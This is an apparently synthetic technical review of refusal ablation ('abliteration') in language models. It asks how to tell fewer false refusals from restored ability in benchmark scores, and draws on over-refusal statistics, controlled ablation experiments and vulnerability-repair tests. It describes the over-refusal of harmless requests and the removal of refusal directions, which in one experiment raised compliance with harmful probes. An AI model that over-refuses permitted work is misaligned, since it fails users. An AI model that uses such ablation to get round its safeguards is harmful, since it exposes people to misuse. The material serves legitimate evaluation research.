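# Telling fewer false refusals from restored ability when refusal is ablated in language models

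## How refusals enter a test score

Chat models are language models trained to answer questions and follow instructions. The same training teaches them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but they sometimes refuse harmless ones too. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary question about stopping a running program. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, replied, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities". The same base model, fine-tuned instead on examples that begin by reflecting on what the user wants, named the "kill" command.

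A refusal is a response in which the model declines to attempt the task. A false refusal, which many papers call over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute false refusals to surface resemblance to harmful requests: a model trained on stock refusal phrases learns to react to wording such as "blow up", even when the request is about blowing up a balloon.

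Refusal ablation aims to suppress a model's refusals without changing anything else, by editing its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Practitioners call it abliteration. The ablated model is the original model after this change.

An ablated model sometimes scores higher than its original on a test of coding, mathematics or security. The ablation may have restored ability that the habit of refusing had impaired, or the model may now be answering questions it could always have answered but used to refuse. The test score alone usually can't distinguish between these explanations.

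### The identity and the ceiling

Most tests give a question one point or none, and a refusal gets none. Call the share of questions to which the model gives a usable answer its answer rate. Accuracy among answered is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered, and the total score is the number of correct answers divided by all questions. Then

total score = answer rate × accuracy among answered

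because the number of answered questions cancels.

Suppose the original model refuses 20 of the 100 coding questions on a test and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Its answer rate is 80%, its accuracy among answered questions is 80% and its total score is 64%. The ablated model answers all 100 and gets 80 right. Its total score is 80%, which is 16 points higher, but its accuracy among answered questions is still 80%.

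Effects of this size turn up in real benchmarks. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate a text environment. Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, refused 80.2% of the items, and its successor Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. With refusals taken out of the denominator the two are level, at 36.8% and 36.6%. Multiply by the answer rates and the totals come to about 7% and 22%. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the newer model was three times as good at the task. (The two models did not answer the same items, so even the near-tie needs some care.)

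Ending refusals alone can raise a model's score by at most the share of questions that the original model refused. Let r be that share and a the original model's accuracy on the rest, so its score is (1 − r)a. Suppose the ablated model answers everything, its results on the previously answered questions stay the same, and it gets a share b of the previously refused questions right. Its score is then (1 − r)a + rb. The gain is rb, which cannot exceed r because b cannot exceed 1. If the ablated model still refuses some of the previously refused questions, the maximum gain is lower by the share of all questions that these make up.

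In the example the ceiling is 20 points. The table adds two further outcomes for the ablated model.

| | Questions answered | Correct | Accuracy among answered | Total score | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 64 | 80% | 64% | |
| Ablated model, 80 correct | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | +16 |
| Ablated model, 90 correct | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | +26 |
| Ablated model, 70 correct | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% | +6 |

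A rise of 26 points exceeds the ceiling by 6. At least 6 points must therefore come from questions that the original model answered incorrectly, so something besides refusing has changed.

The ceiling is informative only when the rise exceeds r. A smaller rise doesn't show whether ability changed. In the outcome with 70 correct answers, the ablated model may have kept its 64 correct answers and got 6 of the 20 formerly refused questions right, because those were hard. Its ability would then be unchanged. But it could also have got 16 of those 20 right and only 54 of the 80 it used to answer, in which case ablation made it worse at the questions it already answered. The answer rate, the accuracy among answered questions and the total are the same in both cases. The change in the total is rb + (1 − r)(a′ − a), where a′ is the ablated model's accuracy on the questions that the original answered.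 The first term is the gain from answering more questions, and the second is the effect of answering the original ones better or worse. Separating the two terms requires results on individual questions, not just the two totals.

Real gains may also fall far below the ceiling, since the refused questions may be ones the model cannot do. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions, and asked every question that came with a picture a second time with the picture removed. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined 20.3% of the questions without pictures, typically explaining that the figure was missing. The researchers then asked it the declined questions again with explicit permission to guess. It got 24.5% of them right, where random choice would get about 20%. Ending these refusals therefore added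 about 5 points (20.3% × 24.5%), against a ceiling of about 20. These refusals were sensible, whereas a model that refuses a question because it contains the word "kill" may well know the answer. Still, b needs to be measured, because refused questions may not be as easy as the others.

### Tests in which a model cannot refuse

All this assumes that the model can refuse during the test. If the model writes free text and a program or a judge then looks for the answer, the model can refuse instead of answering and lose the point. Coding tests and most mathematics tests work this way.

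In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator instead reads off the probability that the model assigns to each fixed option and takes the most probable one as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse. Its answer rate is therefore 100% both before and after ablation, and r is zero. If the score on such a test changes after refusal ablation, something other than fewer refusals must have caused the change.

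The same set of questions can be run either way. The Japanese examinations are mostly multiple-choice, but Xun and colleagues had the models write out their answers, which allowed GPT-5 mini to decline a fifth of the questions without pictures. To tell whether refusals can affect a benchmark's score, readers therefore need to know how the evaluator collected the answers, even if the benchmark is described as multiple-choice.

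### What to do with a refusal

Evaluators have a few options for scoring refusals, and each of them loses something.

The most common rule is to count a refusal as a wrong answer. In their main results, Xun and colleagues keep all 12,484 scored questions in the denominator for every model and count refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as incorrect. They argue that a model could otherwise raise its apparent accuracy by refusing difficult questions, and that a licensing examination measures correct answers. That's a good argument for ranking models by what a user would get from them. For comparing a model before and after refusal ablation, it is the worst rule to use on its own, because it counts every refusal replaced by a correct answer as a gain in performance.

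Dropping refused questions from the denominator removes that problem, but a model that answers only the questions that are easy for it then gets a high score, and models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets. In GlobeBench, for example, Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of the items that reach back more than 40 turns in the interaction and 40.7% of the others. Its accuracy on answered items is therefore measured on a set that over-represents items reaching back 40 turns or fewer.

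The way refusals are scored can decide the result. Xun and colleagues used their repeated questions to measure the effect of the pictures, meaning accuracy with the picture minus accuracy without it. For GPT-5 mini, that effect is 23.1 points if refusals count as wrong, 12.2 points if refused questions are excluded, and 18.1 points if each refusal is given the accuracy the model reached when told to guess. For the larger GPT-5, the figures are 22.9, 17.0 and 20.1. The smaller model therefore seems to gain slightly more from the pictures than the larger one under the first rule but less under the other two, even though the models' answers to the original questions are the same in all three cases.

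A third practice is to report the refusal rate next to the score. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, gives refused and misformatted answers a score of zero but also lists each model's count of both. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests, or 7.1%, while Claude Opus 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6 refused none. Readers can use these counts to work out the ceiling on any gain from ending refusals, which is 7.1 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and zero for the others. This is the most informative of the three practices, but it doesn't show how well the model would have answered the refused questions, and it depends on refusals being labelled correctly.

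The right scoring rule also depends on the purpose of the test. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) is a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on a model. It scores "I don't know" as a pass in its hallucination tests, where the danger is invented facts, and as a failure in its over-refusal tests.

### How often chat models refuse harmless prompts

The ceiling r matters more the larger it is, and actual refusal rates vary greatly with the model and the subject.

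*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the classic measurement of false refusals. It consists of 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types, that resemble unsafe questions in vocabulary. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Annotators sorted the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that decline and then answer anyway. Any direct attempt to answer counted as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so an XSTest result is a kind of answer rate and doesn't measure ability.

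Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, nearly all of them questions about private details of fictional characters. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 again without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model had learned nothing new, but on a test made of such questions the drop in full refusals alone could have raised its score by up to 24 points.

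Those figures are out of date, and current models do much better on the old test sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated for the models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some current models still fail to answer safe prompts in harder sets. OR-Bench is a larger collection of safe prompts that a model may mistake for unsafe ones, and Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in its hard subset. A separate classifier on the provider's side blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused only 6.2%. Nearly all the refusals in *GlobeBench* also came from the provider, with a notice about restricted cyber content.

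The distinction matters for ablation studies because refusal ablation changes the model but not any filter around it. When researchers run a model on their own machines without such filters, r includes only the refusals the model itself writes. A published rate for a commercial service may be several times higher than this r.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies how often models invent software packages that don't exist when they answer programming prompts. In runs from April 2026, it found refusal rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.0% for DeepSeek V3.2, 8.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. The study uses its own definition of refusal, which may be broader than an explicit refusal, so the higher figures call for some caution. If they are even roughly right, ending refusals could account for a double-digit rise in scores on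 some coding tests.

Biology is the extreme case. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials on prompts that the benchmark classes as benign (12 prompts with five trials each; 95% interval 82% to 96%). Under the same baseline framing, DeepSeek R1 refused none of its 180 trials, which also included less benign prompts. Changing the framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7% over the whole set. The original and ablated models should therefore get exactly the same wording, or the comparison will include the effect of the prompt.

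Indirect evidence suggests that models refuse very few ordinary mathematics questions. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on two versions of a set of safety examples. Responses in the first version opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, while the second version kept only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the safe XSTest questions after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, barely changed, from 56.6% to 57.0%. If refusals had been lowering its GSM8K score much, such a large increase in compliance should have raised it. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score was 32.1% with the first version and 35.4% with the second. Slightly fewer refusals might explain this rise, but it is also small enough to be variation between separate training runs. Scores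 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by more, with Llama's almost 6 points lower after the second version and Mistral's more than 4 points higher.

HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, likewise contains little that a safety-trained model would refuse. A refusal rate near zero is a reasonable guess, but counting the refusals is easy and more reliable.

### A fall in score that may be caution

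Conversely, a newer model that refuses more can appear to know less. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, ranging from common knowledge to obscure facts about minor institutions and little-cited researchers. Li reports scores on the 1,311 questions that passed a check for ambiguity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. It would be odd if lost knowledge explained this 21.5-point drop.

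On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. A refusal here is a reply such as "I don't know", which Li scores as zero, the same as a confident wrong answer. The pattern is milder in the later Claude Opus models, whose scores fell from 73.5% for Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8 as refusals became more frequent. When Li subtracts a small penalty for wrong answers, the order of the Opus models largely reverses.

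Li concludes that if Sonnet 4 has at least as much knowledge as its predecessor, most of the gap is refusal policy. It is plausible that Sonnet 4 still holds the facts, because the earlier model produced them, but the data do not prove it. Part of the older model's lead may also be luck, since a model that rarely declines will sometimes guess right, and without a penalty for wrong answers every lucky guess counts as knowledge. In addition, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet are different models with different training, so the comparison does not hold ability fixed. Refusal ablation avoids differences in knowledge between generations by starting from one model and trying to change only the refusing, but experimenters still need to check whether it changes anything else.

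### Why a score might rise after ablation

Fewer refusals are the first explanation to examine, and the refusal counts of the two models put a limit on it.

The phrase "restored ability" implies that the model gives better answers after ablation. That could happen, because a model may hedge, or leave out the useful part of a solution, on questions that it nominally answers, and an ablation that removed the hedging would improve those answers. Such an improvement has to appear on questions that the original model already attempted. Damage from the ablation would lower scores on those same questions, so the two effects can offset each other.

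Ablating refusal may also change the form of the answers. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 refused nothing but returned 181 of 1,490 answers in an unusable format, and each scored zero. As with refusals, the share of these answers limits the possible gain, so better formatting alone could raise the score by at most 12.1 points. If the ablated model writes more, its score may also rise because a grader has more chances to find the right answer.

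Bias, a tendency to give one kind of answer whatever the question, can also affect a score. Xun and colleagues found that Lingshu-I 8B, a medical model, chose option A 17 percentage points more often than the answer key did on questions whose options were pictures. If ablation shifts a bias like this, the score will rise on any test whose key favours the answers the model now prefers. Similarly, on yes-or-no questions, a model that becomes more likely to answer "yes, this code is vulnerable" will find more of the real vulnerabilities without being better at telling safe code from unsafe.

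Chance alone can move a score by several points on a small test. A score near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Testing both models on the same questions helps, but individual answers still flip between right and wrong. When Xun and colleagues removed the pictures from the questions for Hulu-Med 4B, another medical model, 16.3% of its results flipped, while its total moved by 0.3 points. They attributed the flips to random drift because the medical models had shown little sign of reading the pictures. The flips nearly cancelled out over 2,579 questions, but on a test of 100 questions, sixteen such flips would typically leave a net change of about four points in either direction.

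## Small models on authorised security tasks

Refusals are likely to hide ability in security work, because defenders have to use the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live computer systems in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Campbell and colleagues also count evasive and generic answers as refusals, so a stricter definition would give lower rates.

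In May 2026, researchers tested whether refusal ablation recovers ability on authorised security tasks in four small open-weight chat models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the smaller SmolLM2-360M. Ablation raised the Qwen models' average security score from 0.46 to 0.50, and fewer refusals could account for the whole increase. Extra training on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, and fewer refusals could account for less than half of that increase.

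### How the experiment scored the models

The main test had 60 prompts. Thirty were authorised defensive tasks, such as repairing code open to SQL injection (where an attacker slips database commands into an input field), assessing a reported vulnerability or analysing a patch. Twenty were general tasks covering arithmetic, logic, Python expressions, JSON formatting and short instructions. The other ten were out-of-scope probes, which are high-level requests for unauthorised activity that a model should refuse.

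The experimenters separately recorded refusals, attempts (replies that are neither empty nor refusals), the security score, the general score, unsafe compliance and output instability. If they had reported only the security score, an ablation that also made the model comply with harmful requests would have looked like a pure improvement.

Simple programs scored the replies. Each task has a list of concepts that a good answer should contain, and the score is the share of them the program finds in the reply. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains an explicit refusal phrase. A reply to an out-of-scope probe counts as unsafe compliance if it contains procedural language and no refusal phrase.

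Tasks earn partial credit, so the average score on attempted tasks replaces accuracy among answered questions. The ceiling on what ending refusals can add still holds, though the true ceiling is slightly lower if a refusal earns a little credit by mentioning a required concept.

Each ablation in this experiment removes one or more directions, meaning patterns in the model's activations, while the model runs. A refusal direction is a pattern associated with refusing. The experimenters also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained on new examples while the model's own weights stay fixed. The table averages results across the three Qwen models, so each row is based on 90 replies to security tasks, 60 to general tasks and 30 to out-of-scope probes.

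| Condition | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Original model, authorisation stated in the prompt | 0.47 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random-direction control | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal ablation, single direction | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Refusal ablation, several directions | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
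| Ablation of a harmless direction | 0.44 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Ablation of a topic-matched refusal direction | 0.43 | 14% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| General-training adapter | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Task-trained adapter | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Refusal-suppression adapter | 0.87 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Refusal suppression plus general training | 0.84 | 0% | 0.86 | 0.27 |

### Four points from ablation

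Single-direction ablation cut refusals from 17% to 11% of the security tasks. Fewer refusals could therefore account for a gain of up to 6 points, which is enough to explain the whole 4-point gain.

A more realistic estimate uses the original models' average score on the tasks they attempted. If refusals score zero, that average was 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55. Answering another 6% of the tasks at that level would add about 3 points, close to the observed gain of 4. After ablation, the average on attempted tasks was 0.50 / 0.89, or about 0.56. The two averages cover slightly different tasks, but they provide no evidence that the answers improved.

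The random-direction control further weakens the case for ablation. A random direction has no particular connection with refusal, so removing it shows the effect of simply disturbing the model. On these tasks, removing it reduced refusals to 11%, the same as removing the refusal direction, and raised the score to 0.47. Removing the refusal direction gave a score 3 points higher, equivalent to fewer than three fully correct answers in 90.

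Stating in the prompt that the work was authorised produced the same two figures, 11% and 0.47, without any change to the model. This control tests whether the model refuses only because it doesn't know what the request is for. If a sentence of context works as well as ablation, researchers learn little from ablation that they couldn't learn from ordinary prompting.

The effect of mentioning authorisation varies between models, though. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rephrased the refused prompts without the authorisation, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as attempts to trick them. Experimenters therefore have to run the prompt control on the models they study.

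Two further controls vary the direction removed. The first removes a direction associated with harmless prompts, to test whether removing any meaningful pattern would have the same effect. It also reduced refusals to 11%, but the score fell to 0.44. The second control concerns the prompts used to find the refusal direction. If the harmful prompts are mostly about security and the harmless ones are not, the direction may partly represent security as a subject, so this control matches their topics to remove that difference. Ablating the resulting direction gave a score of 0.43, 3 points below the original, although unsafe compliance rose to 0.30.

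The five ablations in the table scored between 0.43 and 0.51, some below and some above the original model's 0.46. The small gain depends on which refusal direction the experimenters remove, and a gain from restored ability should depend less on that choice.

### The same models on a different set of prompts

The experimenters first ran a pilot with 26 prompts. Judging by the refusal rates, about a dozen of these appear to have been security tasks. The same kind of single-direction ablation lowered the security score of all three Qwen models there.

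| Model | Pilot, original | Pilot, ablated | Main test, original | Main test, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.29 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | 0.39 | about 0.46 | about 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the three-model averages and the scores of the other two models.)

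After ablation, the 3B model's score fell 8 points in the pilot and rose 15 in the main test. Its score before ablation differs by 22 points between the two tests, so the choice of prompts affects the score more than ablation does. The 0.5B model is the only Qwen model whose score moved in the same direction in both tests, falling each time.

Taken alone, the 3B model's 15-point gain is the best evidence for restored ability in the ablation results. The three models together produced about five fewer refusals in 90 replies. If all five were in the 3B model, ending them could have added up to 17 points to its score on 30 tasks, or about 9 points if it answered them as well as the models answered the rest. The other 6 points might then reflect better answers or luck. The 3B model's refusals may also have fallen by more than five while another model's rose. The gain deserves little weight until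 someone replicates it, particularly because the pilot result was in the opposite direction.

Repeated runs support that caution. The main test used each model's single most probable reply. When the experimenters instead sampled replies from the 1.5B model in three separate runs, the original version averaged 0.46 and the ablated version 0.47, so the gain fell from the 6 points shown in the table to 1 point.

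The random-direction control also varied more than its average suggests. When it was applied at five places in the 1.5B model, the security score ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, while the general score stayed at 0.81. A disturbance unrelated to refusal can therefore move the security score by far more than 4 points, so a single random direction is a weak basis for comparison. Testing many random directions would show how large a change must be to stand out from this variation.

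Another series of runs on the 1.5B model showed signs of collateral damage from stronger ablation. As the strength of the refusal-direction ablation increased, the security score fell from 0.60 to 0.50, but the refusal rate on those tasks stayed at 8%, so the model must have been answering some of them worse. In the random-direction control, the score stayed at 0.60 or 0.61 at every strength, so the loss seems specific to the refusal direction. With about a dozen tasks, however, a drop of 0.10 is little more than one task's worth of credit.

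The experiment's error bars come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed prompts and measures how much the average varies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, as did the usual intervals based on the normal distribution. The published error bars for 30 security tasks and 10 probes are therefore probably too narrow. The 90 replies from three models to the same 30 tasks reduce the uncertainty less than replies to 90 different tasks would, because the choice of tasks affects all three models alike.

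### The side effect on harmful requests

Single-direction ablation had a much clearer effect on the out-of-scope probes. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47 (3 to 14 of the 30 replies). It rose from zero to 0.40 in both the 1.5B and the 3B model, from zero to 0.53 in the sampled runs of the 1.5B model, and in all three Qwen models in the pilot. The measure is crude, since it would count a vague reply containing a few steps, but the increase is consistent.

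The random-direction control left unsafe compliance at 0.10. This suggests that the refusal direction is involved in refusing harmful requests, even though removing it hardly helped with the defensive tasks. Ablating several directions gave a similar security score without raising unsafe compliance, so the two effects need not occur together.

The refusal counts may be wrong. At one strength of ablation, the 1.5B model refused none of the pilot's six out-of-scope probes but was still counted as refusing 8% of defensive tasks. It would be strange for a model to help with unauthorised activity but refuse a repair, so the phrase detector may have flagged an ordinary answer that contained words such as "I cannot". If some of the original 17% are such mistakes, the ceiling is lower than 17 points. Evasive replies that the detector missed would raise it.

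Unsafe compliance also rose to 0.30 with the general-training adapter, whose examples contained nothing harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar side effect after fine-tuning larger models, including Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions. In *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were more likely to comply. A rise in unsafe compliance therefore does not prove that an intervention targeted refusals.

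### Forty-one points from training

The task-trained adapter learned from 240 synthetic examples of authorised security work. With it, the models refused none of the 30 tasks and scored 0.87, a gain of 41 points. Ending refusals could account for at most 17 of those points, so at least 24 must have another cause.

The improvement on tasks that the original models already attempted must be larger still. Even if the adapter earned full marks on every task that the original models refused, it would need to average about 0.84 on the remaining tasks to reach 0.87 overall. The original models averaged about 0.55 on those remaining tasks. Errors in the refusal labels are unlikely to change this conclusion, because refusals would have to make up at least 41% of the original replies to explain the whole gain.

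The refusal-suppression adapter also scored 0.87, so training aimed at refusals raised the average score no more than training on the tasks did.

The experimenters describe the training as recovering useful security behaviour. "Recovering" suggests that the models already had the skill, but the scores fit at least three explanations. The adapter may have added new security skills, drawn out knowledge that the models rarely used, or trained them to write answers containing the words that the scoring program checks for. A model that repairs a query correctly can lose credit if it shows only the corrected code and doesn't name the technique.

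*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Strozzi trained adapters for Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on worked reasoning problems, and scored most of the test with a program that looked for a final line in a fixed format. The original 4B model scored 0 out of 200 this way, although it often reached the right answer. When a language model judged the replies instead, the original model scored 85.0% without written guidance on how to solve the problem and 84.0% with it. The trained model scored 92.0% without guidance and 98.5% with it. Training therefore improved the answers by 7 to 14.5 points, but the format-checking program would have shown a gain of more than 80.

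The security scoring is less strict than that, because it gives partial credit and counts concepts that appear anywhere in the reply. Strozzi's remedy would still work here. A judge that accepts any correct wording could rescore the replies of both the original and the trained models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, also recommends testing format-following separately from the skill of interest.

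### Skill or the expected wording

The general-training adapter offers a partial check. Its 480 general examples raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.88. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the models much arithmetic or logic, so most of this gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The task-trained adapter was trained only on security examples but also raised the general score, to 0.83, which is hard to explain as a gain in security skill.

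*How2Everything* (2026), which trains and tests models on writing step-by-step instructions, uses the rule that if training mainly teaches a format, the gains should spread across topics, including those absent from the training data. By this rule, a general answering style explains little of the 41 points, because the general-training adapter raised the security score by only 4 points. Part of that gain could come from the adapter's 3-percentage-point reduction in refusals. Most of what the task-trained adapter learned must be specific to security tasks.

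A gain specific to security may not be a gain in skill, however. The required concepts are security terms, and the synthetic training examples are of the same general kind as the test tasks. A model could learn that answers about SQL injection should mention parameterised queries without becoming any better at writing one. Comparison with the general-training adapter can't rule this out, because that adapter wasn't trained on the security vocabulary.

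As a better test, the experimenters asked the 1.5B model to repair four functions and ran the repaired code through unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. The model passed on one function in its original form, with authorisation stated in the prompt, and after single-direction ablation. It passed on two with the task-trained adapter. The model never refused, and the experimenters could extract code from every reply, so neither refusals nor missing code explains the difference.

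But the difference is one function. The model also passed on two after several directions were ablated, which involved no training and left its average security score in the sampled runs at 0.46, the same as the original model's. The adapter scored 0.88 in those runs. The unit tests therefore do not distinguish between two conditions that are 42 points apart on the concept-matching score. That could be because there are only four functions, or because matching concepts is a poor guide to whether a repair works. Unit tests on a few hundred functions would help to show which explanation is right.

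### Which results permit which claims

The experimenters set out rules linking patterns of results to the claims they allow. The last column applies the rules to their own figures.

| Result | Permitted claim | Example in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall, task success stays the same | The intervention reduced refusals | Single-direction ablation, if the 4 points are noise |
| Refusals fall, task success rises, general score holds | The model became more useful on authorised tasks | Task-trained adapter |
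| Refusals fall, general score falls | Refusing and competence may be entangled | Possibly the strongest ablation of the 1.5B model, where the general score fell from 0.81 to 0.75 |
| Refusals fall, unsafe compliance rises | The scope for misuse grew | Single-direction ablation |
| Changing the prompt and changing the model give different results | The two interventions have distinct effects | Unsafe compliance of 0.07 with the prompt and 0.47 with ablation |
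| The random-direction control matches the ablation | The experiment has not validated the refusal direction | Refusals on security tasks, at 11% in both cases |

Several rules can apply to the same intervention. Single-direction ablation matches the random control on refusals of defensive tasks but differs sharply from it on harmful requests, so the direction is valid for harmful requests and unproven for defensive tasks. The rules also set no minimum size for a change, so a reader who takes the rise from 0.46 to 0.50 at face value would choose the second row, while one who allows for noise would choose the first.

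The second row supports a claim about usefulness but not one about ability, because a model that answers more tasks without answering them any better also meets the row's conditions.

The models' small size may also partly explain the negative result for ablation. A model with half a billion parameters may have little security skill for refusals to hide, and ablation can change little in a model that rarely refuses. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, found that a related 3B coding model seldom refused and gained nothing from ablation, while larger models that did refuse gained a great deal.

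## Two pairs of larger models finding and repairing vulnerabilities

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 27 billion, both about ten times the size of the largest model in the May experiment. They compared each with an ablated version that a third party had released publicly. Every task was defensive, such as deciding whether code is vulnerable or repairing a known flaw.

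On Java repairs, the ablated Gemma produced more than twice as many usable patches as the original and three times as many that passed every test. Nearly all of that difference comes from prompts that mention authorisation or use security terms. The original did slightly better at the final test when prompts used ordinary code-review language. Both ablated models were also better than the originals at finding vulnerable lines, but refusals can explain very little of that difference.

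### Coverage, quality and three wordings

Li and colleagues define usefulness as coverage multiplied by answer quality. Coverage corresponds to the answer rate, and answer quality corresponds to the accuracy among answered questions. A malformed answer lowers coverage just as an explicit refusal does.

The five tasks run from shallow to deep. A model says whether a piece of code is vulnerable, names the type of weakness from a public catalogue called CWE, points to the vulnerable lines, finds the root cause, and writes a patch. Gemma did all five tasks, and Qwen did the first three.

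Each task comes in three wordings, with the same code and scoring. The neutral version asks for an ordinary code review. The authorised version adds that this is an internal security review with permission to inspect the code. The third version uses professional security terms and asks, for example, about exploitability or attacker-controlled input.

Repairing a flaw takes the same skill in all three versions, so if ablation had restored that skill, the ablated model should also lead under neutral wording. If it leads only under security wording, that suggests the original model was reacting to the words. This test is imperfect because security terms can also tell a model what to look for, and a model might refuse because of the code itself.

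### The Java repairs

The main repair test used 59 known vulnerabilities in real Java projects, each presented in the three wordings, for 177 tasks per model. A patch had to be usable, apply to the source code and compile. It then had to block a test that triggers the vulnerability, and finally pass the project's wider validation tests.

| Stage reached | Original | Ablated | Original, share of usable | Ablated, share of usable |
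|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 | 120 | | |
| Applies to the code | 44 | 115 | 83% | 96% |
| Compiles | 16 | 58 | 30% | 48% |
| Blocks the trigger | 3 | 12 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Fully validated | 2 | 6 | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The original model gave no usable patch for 124 of the 177 tasks, so giving usable answers to all of them could in principle add up to 70 percentage points to any of these totals. The share of tasks with a compiling patch rose by 24 points, from 9% to 33%. Because that gain is far below 70 points, greater coverage alone could explain it, and the comparison doesn't show whether anything else changed.

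The ablated model produced 42 more compiling patches than the original. If its 120 usable patches had compiled at the original's rate, about 36 would have compiled, instead of the 58 that did. About 20 of the 42 additional patches can therefore come from answering more often, and about 22 from a higher success rate per answer. Those 22 may reflect better code, but the two rates cover different tasks, and the 53 that the original answered may have been harder or easier than the rest.

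Chance may also account for some of the 18-point difference in compile rates. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 33 points. But each vulnerability appears three times, so the answers aren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

The counts at the final stage are too small to compare success rates. One more validated patch from the original model would have put it ahead, at 5.7% of usable answers against 5.0%. The totals of 2 and 6 are also weak evidence. If each of the eight successes had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Li and colleagues also treat the data at this stage as sparse and base their claim on the earlier stages. The figures support the claim that the ablated release produced many more patches that compiled on this mix of prompts,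 but not that its usable patches were more likely to fix the flaw.

### Where the lead comes from

Given the same 59 vulnerabilities each time, the original Gemma produced 32 usable patches under neutral wording, 13 when the prompt mentioned authorisation and 8 when it used security terms.

| Wording | Tasks | Usable, original | Usable, ablated | Compiling, original | Compiling, ablated | Validated, original | Validated, ablated |
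|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59 | 32 | 40 | 11 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Authorised and security terms combined | 118 | 21 | 80 | 5 | 39 | 0 | 5 |

The ablated model averaged 40 usable patches per 59 tasks under the two security-related wordings, the same as under neutral wording. It produced 8 more usable patches than the original under neutral wording and 59 more across the two security-related wordings combined. This is good evidence that most of the gain in coverage comes from removing a reaction to wording, because the original could already produce many more patches when the wording was neutral.

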